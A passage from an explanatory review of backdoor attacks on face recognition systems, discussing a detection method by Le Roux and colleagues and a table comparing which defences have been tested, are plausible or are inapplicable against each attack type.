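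The tests covered only one-to-one backdoors with digital patterns, but Le Roux and colleagues expect the method to work against all-to-one attacks too. It might also detect weight surgery, because that attack changes the embeddings of the chosen people. In the idealised examples used earlier, and with a perfect translation, the two models' similarity would fall from 1 to about 0.55 for a shattered person and 0.71 for someone merged with another. Real models never agree perfectly, so 0.71 might not stand out.

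A second detector might expose a backdoored face detector, but pairing extractors would not, because both extractors would receive the same crooked picture. Le Roux and colleagues measured the landmark shifts described earlier against another detector, MTCNN. They did this to measure the attack, not as a defence, but gaps that large would be easy to notice.

### Attacks and defences compared

"Tested" below means researchers tried at least one defence of that kind on the attack, whatever the result. "Plausible" means the defence could work in principle, and "inapplicable" means the attack lacks something the defence relies on.

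| Attack | Training-data checks | Rank test | Weight comparison | Trigger search | Picture screening | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accessory, closed-set classifier | Tested, weak | Inapplicable | Plausible | Tested, mixed | Tested, weak | Plausible |
| Edited make-up, closed-set classifier | Plausible | Inapplicable | Plausible | Plausible | Tested, good on a small sample | Plausible |
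| Coloured light, closed-set classifier | Plausible | Inapplicable | Plausible | Tested | Plausible | Plausible |
| One-to-one pattern, extractor | Plausible | Inapplicable | Tested | Inapplicable | Plausible | Tested, mixed |
| All-to-one pattern under one name, extractor | Tested, good | Inapplicable | Plausible | Plausible if adapted | Plausible | Plausible |
| All-to-one pattern with shuffled names, extractor | Plausible for label checks | Inapplicable | Plausible | Plausible if adapted | Plausible | Plausible |
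| Weight surgery | Inapplicable | Tested, but a variant passes | Plausible | Inapplicable | Inapplicable | Plausible |
| FIBA mask at enrolment | Inapplicable | Inapplicable | Inapplicable | Inapplicable | Plausible | Plausible |
| Backdoored detector | Plausible | Inapplicable | Plausible | Inapplicable | Plausible | Plausible with a second detector |
| Backdoored antispoofer | Plausible | Inapplicable | Plausible | Plausible, but not Neural Cleanse | Plausible | Plausible with a second antispoofer |
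| Flipped bit or altered chip | Inapplicable | Inapplicable | Inapplicable | Inapplicable | Plausible | Plausible on separate hardware |

The table leaves out the gradual poisoning of stored references, against which Lovisotto and colleagues tested their own detector. No test described here covers a backdoored detector or antispoofer, poisoning with shuffled names, a flipped bit, an altered chip, or the variant of weight surgery that passes the rank test. The only defence reported as tested against FIBA is retraining the extractor, which failed.
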